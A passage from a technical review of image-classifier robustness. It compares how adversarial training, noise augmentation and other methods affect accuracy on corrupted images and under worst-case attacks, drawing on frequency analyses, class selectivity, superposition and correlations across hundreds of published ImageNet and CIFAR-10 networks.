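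There is less evidence on AugMix. Kireev and colleagues measured its large gain in robustness to corruptions but did not test the AugMix network against worst-case perturbations. They attacked only the ordinary network and three networks trained on worst-case perturbations, which were all substantially more robust than the ordinary one at l2 budgets from 0.05 to 0.5. The closest available comparison is the network that Laugros and colleagues trained on ten degradations. Its results suggest that AugMix alone would not help much against worst-case perturbations, but this is a guess because AugMix uses different transformations.

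Hardly any of these attack results meet the current standard, which is AutoAttack. The experiments by Ford, Laugros, Rusak and their colleagues predate it, and Kireev and colleagues ran only one of its four component attacks, the version of PGD that uses cross-entropy loss. This matters most for the positive results, because the moderate gain from Gaussian augmentation and the slight gain that Rusak and colleagues report could both shrink under a stronger attack.

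Adversarial logit pairing is a defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it improved accuracy on corrupted images from a reduced version of ImageNet. That gain may have been real, but it is evidence that the two kinds of robustness improve together only if the defence also made the network more robust to attacks. Kireev and colleagues point out that later evaluations cast doubt on this.

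### Small budgets and shifts other than corruption

The finding that small budgets help and large ones hurt has raised the question of whether the same is true for other changes between training and use. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies spurious correlations, which arise when a feature accompanies the right label in the training data but not afterwards. In a standard example, the background of the training photographs usually indicates whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird. A classifier that relies on the background fails when a water bird appears over land.

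Earlier theory had found a tradeoff in which adversarial training increases reliance on such features. Wang and colleagues looked for exceptions in a setting simple enough to solve. Each input has a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that agrees with it in some share of the training data, for example 95%. Both features have Gaussian noise around their class centres. The procedure has four steps:

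1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Move every training point by a small budget in the direction that most hurts this classifier.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to the moved points.
4. Compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

Training on perturbed data made the classifier worse under both l2 and l-infinity budgets when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more cleanly than the core feature. Training with l-infinity perturbations helped when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature separated the classes more cleanly. The l2 perturbations gave no consistent gain.

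A small calculation suggests why the ease of separation matters. An l-infinity perturbation moves every feature by the same amount. Suppose the class centres lie 3 from zero on the core feature and 1 on the spurious one. For a typical point, a perturbation of 0.5 reduces these distances to 2.5 and 0.5, so the core feature goes from three to five times as strong as the spurious one. If the distances are swapped, the same perturbation weakens the core feature proportionally more, and the classifier relies even more heavily on the spurious one.

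Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with linear classifiers on synthetic two-feature data, both for their two-stage procedure and for standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbation at every step. They say that the ease of separating features is hard to measure in real data. Their result therefore shows that a small perturbation budget can help or hurt depending on the data, but it does not predict which will happen for a given image classifier.

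The results on photographs are less encouraging. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on pictures collected because they fool classifiers, many with unusual backgrounds or partly hidden objects. The ordinary network scored 5.9% and the l2 adversarially trained one 5.5%. Both scored 33.2% on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes. The researchers had tuned the perturbation budget for the corruption benchmark, so another budget might do slightly better, but these results don't suggest that worst-case training helps with natural occlusion or clutter.

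### The experiments side by side

Each figure in the table is the change from the ordinary network in the same experiment. The figures from Ford and colleagues and from Kireev and colleagues are in percentage points of accuracy. Those from Laugros and colleagues, whose ten degradations did not include fog, are in hundredths of the robustness score. The noise and blur figures are averages over the kinds each group tested.

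| Training method | Noise | Blur | Fog / contrast | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, l-infinity 8/255, CIFAR-10 (Ford and colleagues) | +19 | +7, mostly glass blur | −18 / −15 | Larger gain than from noise training |
| Adversarial, l2 0.1, CIFAR-10 (Kireev and colleagues) | +29 | +8 | −11 / −13 | Substantial gain at l2 budgets up to 0.5 |
| Adversarial, PGD, five ImageNet classes (Laugros and colleagues) | +14 | +16 | no fog / −12 | PGD score from 0.00 to 0.42 |
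| Gaussian noise up to 0.1 on every picture, CIFAR-10 (Ford and colleagues) | +30 | +2 | −19 / −33 | Moderate gain |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 on half the pictures, CIFAR-10 (Kireev and colleagues) | +37 | +9 | −10 / −10 | Not tested |
| Gaussian noise up to 0.4 on every picture, ImageNet (Ford and colleagues) | +28 | +6 | −6 / −6 | Moderate gain |
| Ten degradations together, five ImageNet classes (Laugros and colleagues) | +15 | +17 | no fog / +11 | PGD score from 0.00 to 0.01 |

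## Experiments on why the transfer is partial

Training on worst-case perturbations improves accuracy on noisy images but lowers it on foggy ones, while training on degraded images gives almost no protection against attacks. The explanation with the best experimental support is that ordinary networks depend heavily on fine detail. This accounts for much of how worst-case training affects robustness to degradation, but it doesn't explain why training on degraded images fails to stop attacks.

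### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks work because networks use patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They perturbed training pictures until an ordinary network assigned each one to a different class, and then relabelled each picture as that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. A network trained on these pictures still labelled ordinary test photographs far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

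Gilmer and Hendrycks replied the same year, in *Adversarial Example Researchers Need to Expand What is Meant by "Robustness"*, that this is one case of models' wider reliance on brittle statistical patterns, which fog or noise can destroy just as an attacker can.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), which Gilmer also co-authored, supports this view with an experiment. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Networks reached over 30% accuracy on pictures that looked like simple blobs of colour, and about 50% on pictures containing only fine detail that people can hardly see. Networks can therefore classify many images correctly using patterns that people don't use, and nothing in ordinary training discourages this.

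Even if both kinds of failure come from relying on brittle patterns, a remedy for one may not fix the other. An image contains many predictive patterns, and each training method discourages reliance only on those that its own perturbations disturb.

### Sensitivity to each frequency

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and make up its fine texture. Photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies.

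To find out which waves disturb a network, Yin and colleagues made a Fourier heat map:

1. Take one wave pattern and scale it to a fixed l2 length, 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet.
2. Add it to or subtract it from each test picture, choosing the sign at random.
3. Record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat for every wave, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

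The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors when images were perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them somewhat at the lowest ones. Tests with filtered noise gave the same result. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other networks on noise containing only the lowest frequencies, but far more than both on noise containing only high frequencies.

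Corruptions also differ in which frequencies they affect. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Many blurs remove or alter fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mostly change the low frequencies. A network that learns to ignore fine detail should therefore do better on noise and many blurs and worse on fog and reduced contrast, which is what happened in the training experiments.

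The half-space model shows how a network could become more robust to attacks but less robust to fog-like changes. Suppose noise of length 8 lies entirely in the 27 lowest-frequency directions of a CIFAR-10 picture, nine for each colour. Its standard deviation along each direction is about 1.5. If 1% of the squared length of $w$, the direction of the nearest error, lies in those 27 directions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 towards the boundary. If training raises that share to 30%, the standard deviation rises to 0.84, and the boundary has to be 5.5 times as far away to keep the error rate the same. These shares are invented, but Yin and colleagues did find a shift towards low frequencies. PGD perturbations against the ordinary network were spread evenly over the frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low ones.

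Frequency could still be a by-product of these training methods rather than the reason for their effects. To test this, Yin and colleagues put a fixed filter in front of the network and trained it without noise or attacks. The low-pass filter removes fine detail, and the high-pass filter removes the lowest frequencies. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities.

| Pictures | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
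|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 89.3% | 64.5% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

The low-pass filter alone reproduced the gains and losses of noise training and adversarial training, though its gain on noise was smaller. This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation between frequencies and accuracies across fifteen corruptions. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, a mild high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, as the frequency account predicts.

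Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used the gradient of a network's output with respect to the input image to measure the network's sensitivity to different frequencies. They found that this frequency profile depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Adding a penalty that changed the profile during training also improved accuracy on robustness tests.

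### What frequency does not explain

Frequency does not fully explain why the transfer is partial. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random low-frequency noise whose strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but much worse on fog. Its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

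One possible reason is that a network can easily ignore fine detail but has difficulty ignoring low frequencies, because they carry most of the information in photographs. Another possible reason is that the noise matched fog only in the strength of each wave. Real fog combines the waves into a smooth haze, while random combinations of the same waves make irregular blotches.

A network can also improve on noise without losing accuracy on fog. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with AutoAugment, a set of image transformations that an automatic search selected for clean accuracy, after removing its brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the benchmark. Average accuracy on corruptions rose from 77.3% to 86.1%, with gains on impulse noise (54.3% to 85.6%), fog (90.0% to 94.6%) and contrast (82.3% to 95.3%). Accuracy fell only on pixelation. The losses on fog under noise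 training and adversarial training therefore come from the particular perturbations those methods use.

Frequency explains least about attacks. Several failed defences, including JPEG compression, assumed that adversarial perturbations are mostly removable fine detail. The heat map counts against this assumption, because the ordinary network is sensitive at nearly every frequency. Yin and colleagues expected that an attacker restricted to low frequencies would find errors easily, but they did not run that attack.

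The theory of partly random attackers gives a rough estimate of how much longer a perturbation must be if it can use only low frequencies. The lower half of the frequencies along each axis makes up a quarter of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. If the decision boundary is flat and the direction of the nearest error is spread evenly over the frequencies, an attacker limited to that quarter needs a perturbation twice as long. Removing fine detail could then at best double the distance to the nearest error, which would protect few pictures in an ordinary network at the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

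Good results on the heat map don't imply adversarial robustness either, because the map uses one wave at a time, with a random sign, while an attacker can combine thousands of waves and choose each one's size. Poor results are more informative because they can reveal attacks that anyone could carry out without knowing the network's weights. On ImageNet, adding certain single waves of length 24 cut the ordinary network's accuracy below 10%, although the objects stayed recognisable.

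### Class selectivity

A different kind of experiment changes how the network represents classes internally. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, studied class selectivity, the degree to which a single unit responds to one class more than to the others. A unit here is one filter in the network, with its response averaged over the picture. If $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its average response to all the rest, its selectivity is

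$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A unit with an average response of 3 to dogs and 1 to everything else scores 0.5.

They controlled selectivity by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units and a negative one penalizes them. They trained 20 copies of most networks at each setting and 5 copies of the largest one, which makes chance differences less of a worry than in most of these experiments.

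Lowering selectivity made networks more robust to corruptions. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet from 13.5% to 17%. The ResNet-18 improved on all 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast, so lower selectivity did not bring the tradeoff that noise training does. A ResNet-50 improved on 14 of 15 corruptions, and a small CIFAR-10 network on 14 of 19.

The order reversed under FGSM and PGD attacks. Networks with lower selectivity lost accuracy faster than those with higher selectivity as the perturbations grew. This is the clearest evidence that one change in training can push the two kinds of robustness in opposite directions.

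However, the gain against attacks is probably modest. PGD had an l-infinity budget of 16/255 but took steps of only 0.0001, so it needed more than 600 steps to reach the edge of the budget. Forty steps, the number used in a later analysis, cover about 1/255. A network that took more steps to fool may therefore have withstood only very small perturbations. Leavitt and Morcos also report that gradient masking does not fully explain the gain, so it may explain part of it.

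They also tested the reverse, whether training for robustness changes selectivity. AugMix, which improves corruption robustness, slightly lowered selectivity. Adversarial training raised it, and stronger perturbations raised it more. These results fit the idea that selectivity has opposite effects on the two kinds of robustness, but selectivity can't be the main reason for partial transfer. Adversarial training makes networks much better on noise even though it raises selectivity, so some other effect, probably the shift away from fine detail, must outweigh the effect of selectivity.

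Leavitt and Morcos also looked for what caused the reversal. In highly selective networks, the output changed less for a given small change in the input, and units differed more in how easily the input could disturb them. In less selective networks, a perturbation changed the early layers along more independent directions, and attacks did this more than corruptions. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this gives an attacker more to exploit. The evidence is correlational, because these properties were measured as selectivity changed and nobody has varied them separately.

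### Features that interfere with each other

Another candidate cause is that networks pack too many features into too few dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, such as "has wheels". Two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but three cannot. A network with more features than dimensions must let their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If a layer's state is the sum of feature directions $v_i$ of length 1 with strengths $a_i$, reading off feature $j$ gives

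$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The second term is interference from the other features. If three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, raising one feature by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first tested whether attackers can exploit this interference in an artificial task. The input contains a block of numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network has to compress the input into $m$ numbers. The most effective perturbation for turning one class into another can be calculated directly from the network's weights, and PGD found perturbations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical directions).

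When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Superposition is therefore enough to cause vulnerability in this task.

The results on photographs are less conclusive. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The networks had a bottleneck just before the final layer. They measured accuracy under attack using PGD with an l-infinity budget of 2/255.

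| Numbers in the bottleneck | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on corrupted images stayed at 85% to 87% of clean accuracy at every width, so the tight bottleneck reduced accuracy overall without making the network less robust to corruption in particular. Accuracy under attack was low at every width. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that low capacity alone does not explain adversarial vulnerability.

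The same figures also show that superposition in the last layer can't be the main reason these classifiers fail under attack. A bottleneck of ten numbers has room for all ten classes, yet the network was still almost defenceless. Superposition in earlier layers might be the main reason, but the researchers examined only the last layer in detail because its features have known labels. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

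The bottleneck did change the form of the attacks. A perturbation that makes the model classify a truck as a car also raises or lowers the scores of unrelated classes, such as ship and horse. The overlaps between the class directions in the final layer predicted these side effects well when the bottleneck had two numbers (correlation 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). On present evidence, superposition helps to explain attacks, but nothing links it to failures on degraded pictures.

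### Features that survive corruption

Most work on robust and non-robust features concerns attacks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, asked whether the distinction also holds for corruptions. They doubted that the findings on attacks would carry over, because adversarial perturbations resemble pixel-level noise while fog and blur change the structure of the whole picture. They call an internal feature robust to a corruption if it changes little relative to the change in the picture:

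$$\frac{\|z - \hat z\|}{\|x - h(x)\|} < \gamma,$$

where $h(x)$ is the corrupted picture, $z$ and $\hat z$ are the feature's values on the clean and corrupted pictures, and $\gamma$ is a chosen threshold.

In a ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell with depth under both Gaussian noise and fog. To test whether these features matter, Yang and colleagues ranked the channels of the first stage by stability and set either the more stable or the less stable half to zero. They then fitted a new final layer on clean images. The network that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy on corrupted images, and this held across fifteen kinds of corruption.

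Removing channels is an intervention, so the result is more than a correlation. But it is partly expected, because the channels were ranked by how little the same corruption disturbed them. More persuasive evidence comes from a training method that keeps the most stable channels and replaces the rest with altered copies of them. It lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. This suggests that the network has some weakness common to noise, blur and fog, although these experiments don't show that attacks exploit the same weakness.

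### Changes that a norm cannot describe

Part of the mismatch comes from how researchers define the attacker's budget. An l2 or l-infinity budget limits the size of a change, regardless of whether the change alters what the picture shows. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a photograph of a rose hip in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation can each alter some pixel by 240 of the 255 levels and still leave a picture of a rose hip, but another change of the same size turns it into a picture of a different object.

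They propose to measure a perturbation $\delta$ by how far it moves the picture $x$ towards another class:

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u} \frac{\max(\delta \cdot u,\, 0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

Here $u$ ranges over the unsafe directions, which point from $x$ towards training pictures of other classes, and $g(x,u)$ is how far one can go along $u$ before the true label changes. Gaussian noise scores low because very little of its length lies along any one direction, which is also why it rarely crosses a flat boundary.

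A fixed norm budget large enough to include heavy blur or occlusion also includes changes that alter the object itself, which no network should ignore. The small budgets used in adversarial training avoid this problem but exclude most blur and occlusion, so any gain in robustness to those must come from a side effect, such as the shift away from fine detail. The measure that Muthukumar and colleagues propose doesn't predict these side effects. It takes its unsafe directions from the training images, not from a network's errors, so it identifies which changes a network should withstand but not which ones a particular network does.

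## Comparisons across hundreds of published models

Across a mixed collection of published networks, robustness to corruption barely predicts robustness to attack. Hesse and colleagues scored 326 ImageNet networks on both and found a rank correlation of 0.01, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.84).

The attacks were FGSM and ten steps of PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and the corruption and adversarial scores are both relative to clean accuracy. The corruption score has a rank correlation of 0.62 with clean accuracy and 0.80 with accuracy on other kinds of image, such as sketches and silhouettes. The adversarial score correlates 0.44 with clean accuracy and −0.08 with accuracy on those other images, which is again indistinguishable from zero.

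More accurate networks tend to do better on both scores, so we would expect at least a weak positive correlation between them. But holding clean accuracy constant with the standard partial correlation formula changes the correlation from 0.01 to −0.37. Among networks of equal clean accuracy, those that cope better with corruption tended to do worse under attack. This pattern may not hold across all kinds of network, because a single group may be responsible for much of it.

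### A smaller pool with a positive link

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared 55 ImageNet networks in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). Hesse and colleagues cite the 2025 journal version of that study for a positive link between robustness to natural changes and robustness to attacks, and they found a correlation of 0.65 when they reran the comparison on a similar set of models. The 2023 version, however, reports that for a given architecture, adversarial training improves robustness to attacks but harms robustness to most natural changes.

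The 2023 results contain both patterns. The table shows five of the architectures. The ImageNet-C score is 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Architecture | ImageNet-C score, ordinary training | ImageNet-C score, adversarial training | Accuracy under AutoAttack, adversarial training |
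|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.3 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 30.7 | 24.4 | 46.7% |
| ViT-B | 34.3 | 36.6 | 49.7% |
| Swin-B | 45.6 | 39.3 | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 | 40.7 | 60.1% |

Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet-C score for 13 of the 14 architectures that have both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, with ViT-B the only exception. But among all 19 adversarially trained networks, those that do better on corrupted images also tend to do better under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two scores.

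The two kinds of robustness rise together across these models because the networks differ in much more than their training. Liu and colleagues found that larger networks resist attacks better, as do those with newer design features, such as cutting the picture into patches at the input and using larger filters. The same features helped on natural changes. Accuracy on clean images also rises, from 63% for the weakest of the 19 networks to 80% for the strongest, and neither robustness score corrects for it. Choosing a better architecture improves both kinds of robustness, while adversarial training on a fixed architecture usually improves one at the expense of the other, so a pool that varies mainly in architecture will show a positive link.

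Liu and colleagues also measured how much fine detail each network needs to label a picture correctly. In all 14 architectures, the adversarially trained version needed less. This result extends the frequency explanation from a few small networks to most commonly used designs.

### The networks behind the zero

Hesse and colleagues also computed the correlations within subgroups. The two scores were positively correlated for transformers and negatively correlated for convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet set of 1,000 classes. Convolutional networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21k set did not show a negative correlation.

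One family of networks could explain this pattern. The pool contains 19 convolutional architectures trained with three recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which combine heavy data augmentation with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A1 trains for 600 passes through the data, A2 for 300 and A3 for 100. The A1 networks have an average adversarial score of 0.47, compared with 0.12 for the same architectures with ordinary training. Their average corruption score is 0.06, compared with 0.50 with ordinary training.

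These 57 networks make up about a sixth of the pool, and they rank near the top for robustness to attacks but near the bottom for robustness to corruption. If they held the lowest places for corruption and sat on average 85% of the way up the ranking for attacks, the rank correlation across the whole pool could be near zero even if it were about 0.6 among the other 269 networks, close to what Hesse and colleagues found in the smaller pool. The 85% is a guess, so this calculation only shows that one family is large enough to mask a real correlation among the others.

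The corruption scores of this family are also suspiciously low. At a score of 0.06, a network with 80% clean accuracy labels about 5% of corrupted pictures correctly, compared with about 40% for its ordinary counterpart. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes encourage overfitting to the training distribution. A fault in how these networks were run on ImageNet-C could also have produced these numbers, which another group could check by rerunning the test.

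The p-value of 0.84 is also based on the assumption that the 326 networks are independent, although many are closely related. The 19 architectures just described each appear at least four times.

### How the attack changes the scores

The A1 networks' average adversarial score falls from 0.47 to 0.05 under AutoAttack, a better attack. Gradient masking is therefore a more likely explanation for their high original scores than the one Hesse and colleagues suggested, that the longer training recipe moves decision boundaries further from the images. If the boundaries had moved, the score should have stayed high under AutoAttack.

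AutoAttack also seems to have used a smaller budget, which makes the drop more notable. The adversarially trained Swin-B has an AutoAttack score of 0.74 and a clean accuracy of 77%, so its accuracy under attack is 57%. Liu and colleagues measured 57.3% for their Swin-B at 4/255, half the budget of the PGD and FGSM tests. A smaller budget would also explain why adversarially trained networks score higher under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks.

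Hesse and colleagues made several comparisons between groups of models that have the same or nearly the same architectures but differ in one aspect of training. The table gives the average scores before and after each change, all divided by clean accuracy.

| Change | Networks per group | Corruption | PGD and FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
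| A1 recipe | 19 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Larger training set (transformers) | 16 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Pre-training without labels, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Training on labelled and unlabelled pictures | 13 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Vision-language training | 24 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

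Under AutoAttack, only adversarial training makes a large difference. Pre-training without labels appears to improve both kinds of robustness when the attacks are PGD and FGSM, but the gain against attacks disappears under AutoAttack. Most of the other differences in the table are small and are between networks that an attacker can fool almost every time.

The corruption score fell from 0.66 to 0.62 after adversarial training, a change that is not statistically significant. But the score is accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones, and adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 74%. Accuracy on corrupted pictures therefore fell from about 54% to about 46%, a loss that a user would notice.

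Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with captions. They classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, often without any training on ImageNet labels. Relative to clean accuracy, they scored 1.00 on unusual images such as sketches and silhouettes, compared with 0.56 for standard networks with matching image encoders. But they were no better than those networks on ImageNet-C, and they kept only about 1% of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack. Individual models vary a good deal. CLIP-L/14, for example, scored 0.76 on corruption and 0.32 under PGD and FGSM, well above the group's averages. Hesse and colleagues compared only models that existed at the time, so their results are weak evidence about later ones. Still, the results are evidence that a network trained on a wide range of degraded and stylised pictures can have almost no robustness to an attack.

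Almost every network without adversarial training scored below 0.1 under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD and FGSM to AutoAttack lowered the pool's average score from 0.20 to 0.04 and its standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Hesse and colleagues therefore preferred PGD and FGSM, although some of the variation they kept reflects how well a network's gradients guide an attack. The two ways of measuring adversarial robustness have a rank correlation of only 0.64, but Hesse and colleagues report that their statistically significant conclusions about correlations stayed the same under AutoAttack.

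### Six invented networks

A small example shows how strongly these choices can affect a correlation. Networks P to S had ordinary training, and T and U had adversarial training. The attacks use l-infinity budgets, and the test set has 1,000 images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted pictures | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84% | 60% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Q | 82% | 55% | 30% | 0.3% |
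| R | 78% | 45% | 20% | 0.0% |
| S | 76% | 40% | 10% | 0.2% |
| T | 65% | 39% | 60% | 42% |
| U | 60% | 38% | 54% | 40% |

Take only P to S and the weaker attack. The two rankings are identical, so the rank correlation is 1.

With the stronger attack, the same four networks have a rank correlation of 0. None of them labels more than three of the 1,000 attacked pictures correctly, so their order depends on a handful of pictures. The networks still differ in the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but this floor effect hides the difference.

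Adding T and U to the comparison under the weaker attack gives a rank correlation of −0.37 across all six models, because these two adversarially trained models rank highest under attack and lowest on corrupted images. The results for P to S are the same as before, so the change in correlation comes entirely from adding T and U.

Dividing every score by clean accuracy raises the rank correlation to 0.49. T and U then score 0.60 and 0.63 on corrupted pictures, ahead of R at 0.58 and S at 0.53. Before the division, T and U score worst on corrupted pictures.

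### Attacks on pictures that are already degraded

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks remain robust to attack when the underlying images change. They attacked 706 networks built to resist attacks, using images with the fifteen standard corruptions at all five severities and images with natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs and artistic renditions. AutoAttack would have been too slow for so many tests, so they used MM5, a faster attack that gave similar results.

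Robustness fell by an average of 18 percentage points for networks trained against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, and by 27 points for those trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 38 points for artistic renditions, 32 for low contrast and 30 for fog, but only 9 for Gaussian noise and 8 for shot noise. Adversarially trained networks handle fog and low contrast badly even without an attacker, and these conditions also weaken their protection against attacks far more than noise does.

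Networks that were more robust on ordinary pictures were generally more robust on changed ones too, and for many shifts the relationship was close to a straight line. Li and colleagues also found that the more robust networks lost more percentage points of robustness on changed pictures. The best network on their CIFAR-10 list fell 26 points, from 70.7% to 44.4%, while the worst fell 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the best network kept a larger share of its robustness, 63% compared with 58%. Whether progress on ordinary pictures brings diminishing returns therefore depends partly on whether the loss is measured in points or as a proportion.

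Li and colleagues extrapolate from the linear trend to predict that current methods will reach at most 43% robustness on shifted ImageNet images. Extra data, data augmentation and larger networks brought limited or no improvement beyond the trend.

The trend has exceptions. The training method HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, five times the average loss, and fell from 22nd to 57th place when the ranking included changed images and unfamiliar attacks. Robustness to size-limited perturbations also poorly predicted robustness to attacks that shift colours or bend the image.

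These 706 networks are all well above the floor, so their scores have room to vary. Among the twenty whose CIFAR-10 results Li and colleagues list, accuracy on ordinary pictures under attack has a rank correlation of about 0.88 with accuracy on changed pictures without an attack. Like the 0.98 from the ImageNet networks, this figure comes only from adversarially trained networks, and part of it reflects clean accuracy, which also rises along the list.

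### Likeness to biological vision

Another possible predictor is how closely a network resembles biological vision. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tests this on 118 networks using Brain-Score, a library of 106 benchmarks. Some compare a network's internal signals with brain recordings, some compare its mistakes with people's, and some test it on engineering tasks such as recognising reduced-contrast pictures. The paper uses AutoAttack with tiny perturbation budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 to avoid a floor effect.

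The average scores predicted adversarial robustness weakly. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only at the smallest perturbation budget. Scores on the engineering tasks, which are the closest of the three to corruption robustness, explained up to 27% (a correlation of about 0.5), but the link was not significant at the largest budget.

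Some individual benchmarks predicted resistance to attacks much better. The strongest positive correlations came from tests of how networks respond to texture and shape, including pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another. Networks that classified these pictures by outline tended to resist attacks better. Because Hoak and colleagues computed over 300 correlations, a few would look strong by chance, so the agreement among several texture and shape tests is more convincing than any single one.

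In other large comparisons, a network's preference for shape over texture is an unreliable guide to its robustness. In the pool of 326 networks, shape preference had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the corruption score but only 0.17 with the adversarial score. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that adversarially trained networks did best under attack when they relied about equally on shape and texture, and that a stronger preference for shape went with lower clean accuracy. It also supports earlier findings that shape preference does not cause better results on ImageNet-C. Adversarial training increases shape preference, from 0.29 to 0.72 in the matched comparison by Hesse and colleagues. A pool containing some adversarially trained networks could therefore show a link between shape preference and robustness even if shape preference had no effect of its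 own.

The results here also depend on which networks are included. Hoak and colleagues began with 197 available networks and had to drop 79. Seven of those had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, and the team could not run AutoAttack on them, apparently because that stage alters or hides the gradients. Their results therefore leave out the networks that had done most to suggest a link between brain-like design and robustness.

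### What a correlation is worth when choosing a network

The rank correlation between two robustness scores gives the approximate chance that, of two published networks, the one that does better on corrupted images also does better under attack. A correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a chance of about one in two, and 0.65 to roughly three in four, assuming the scores follow a joint normal distribution. Among the 19 adversarially trained networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the same network did better on both in 164 of the 171 possible pairs.

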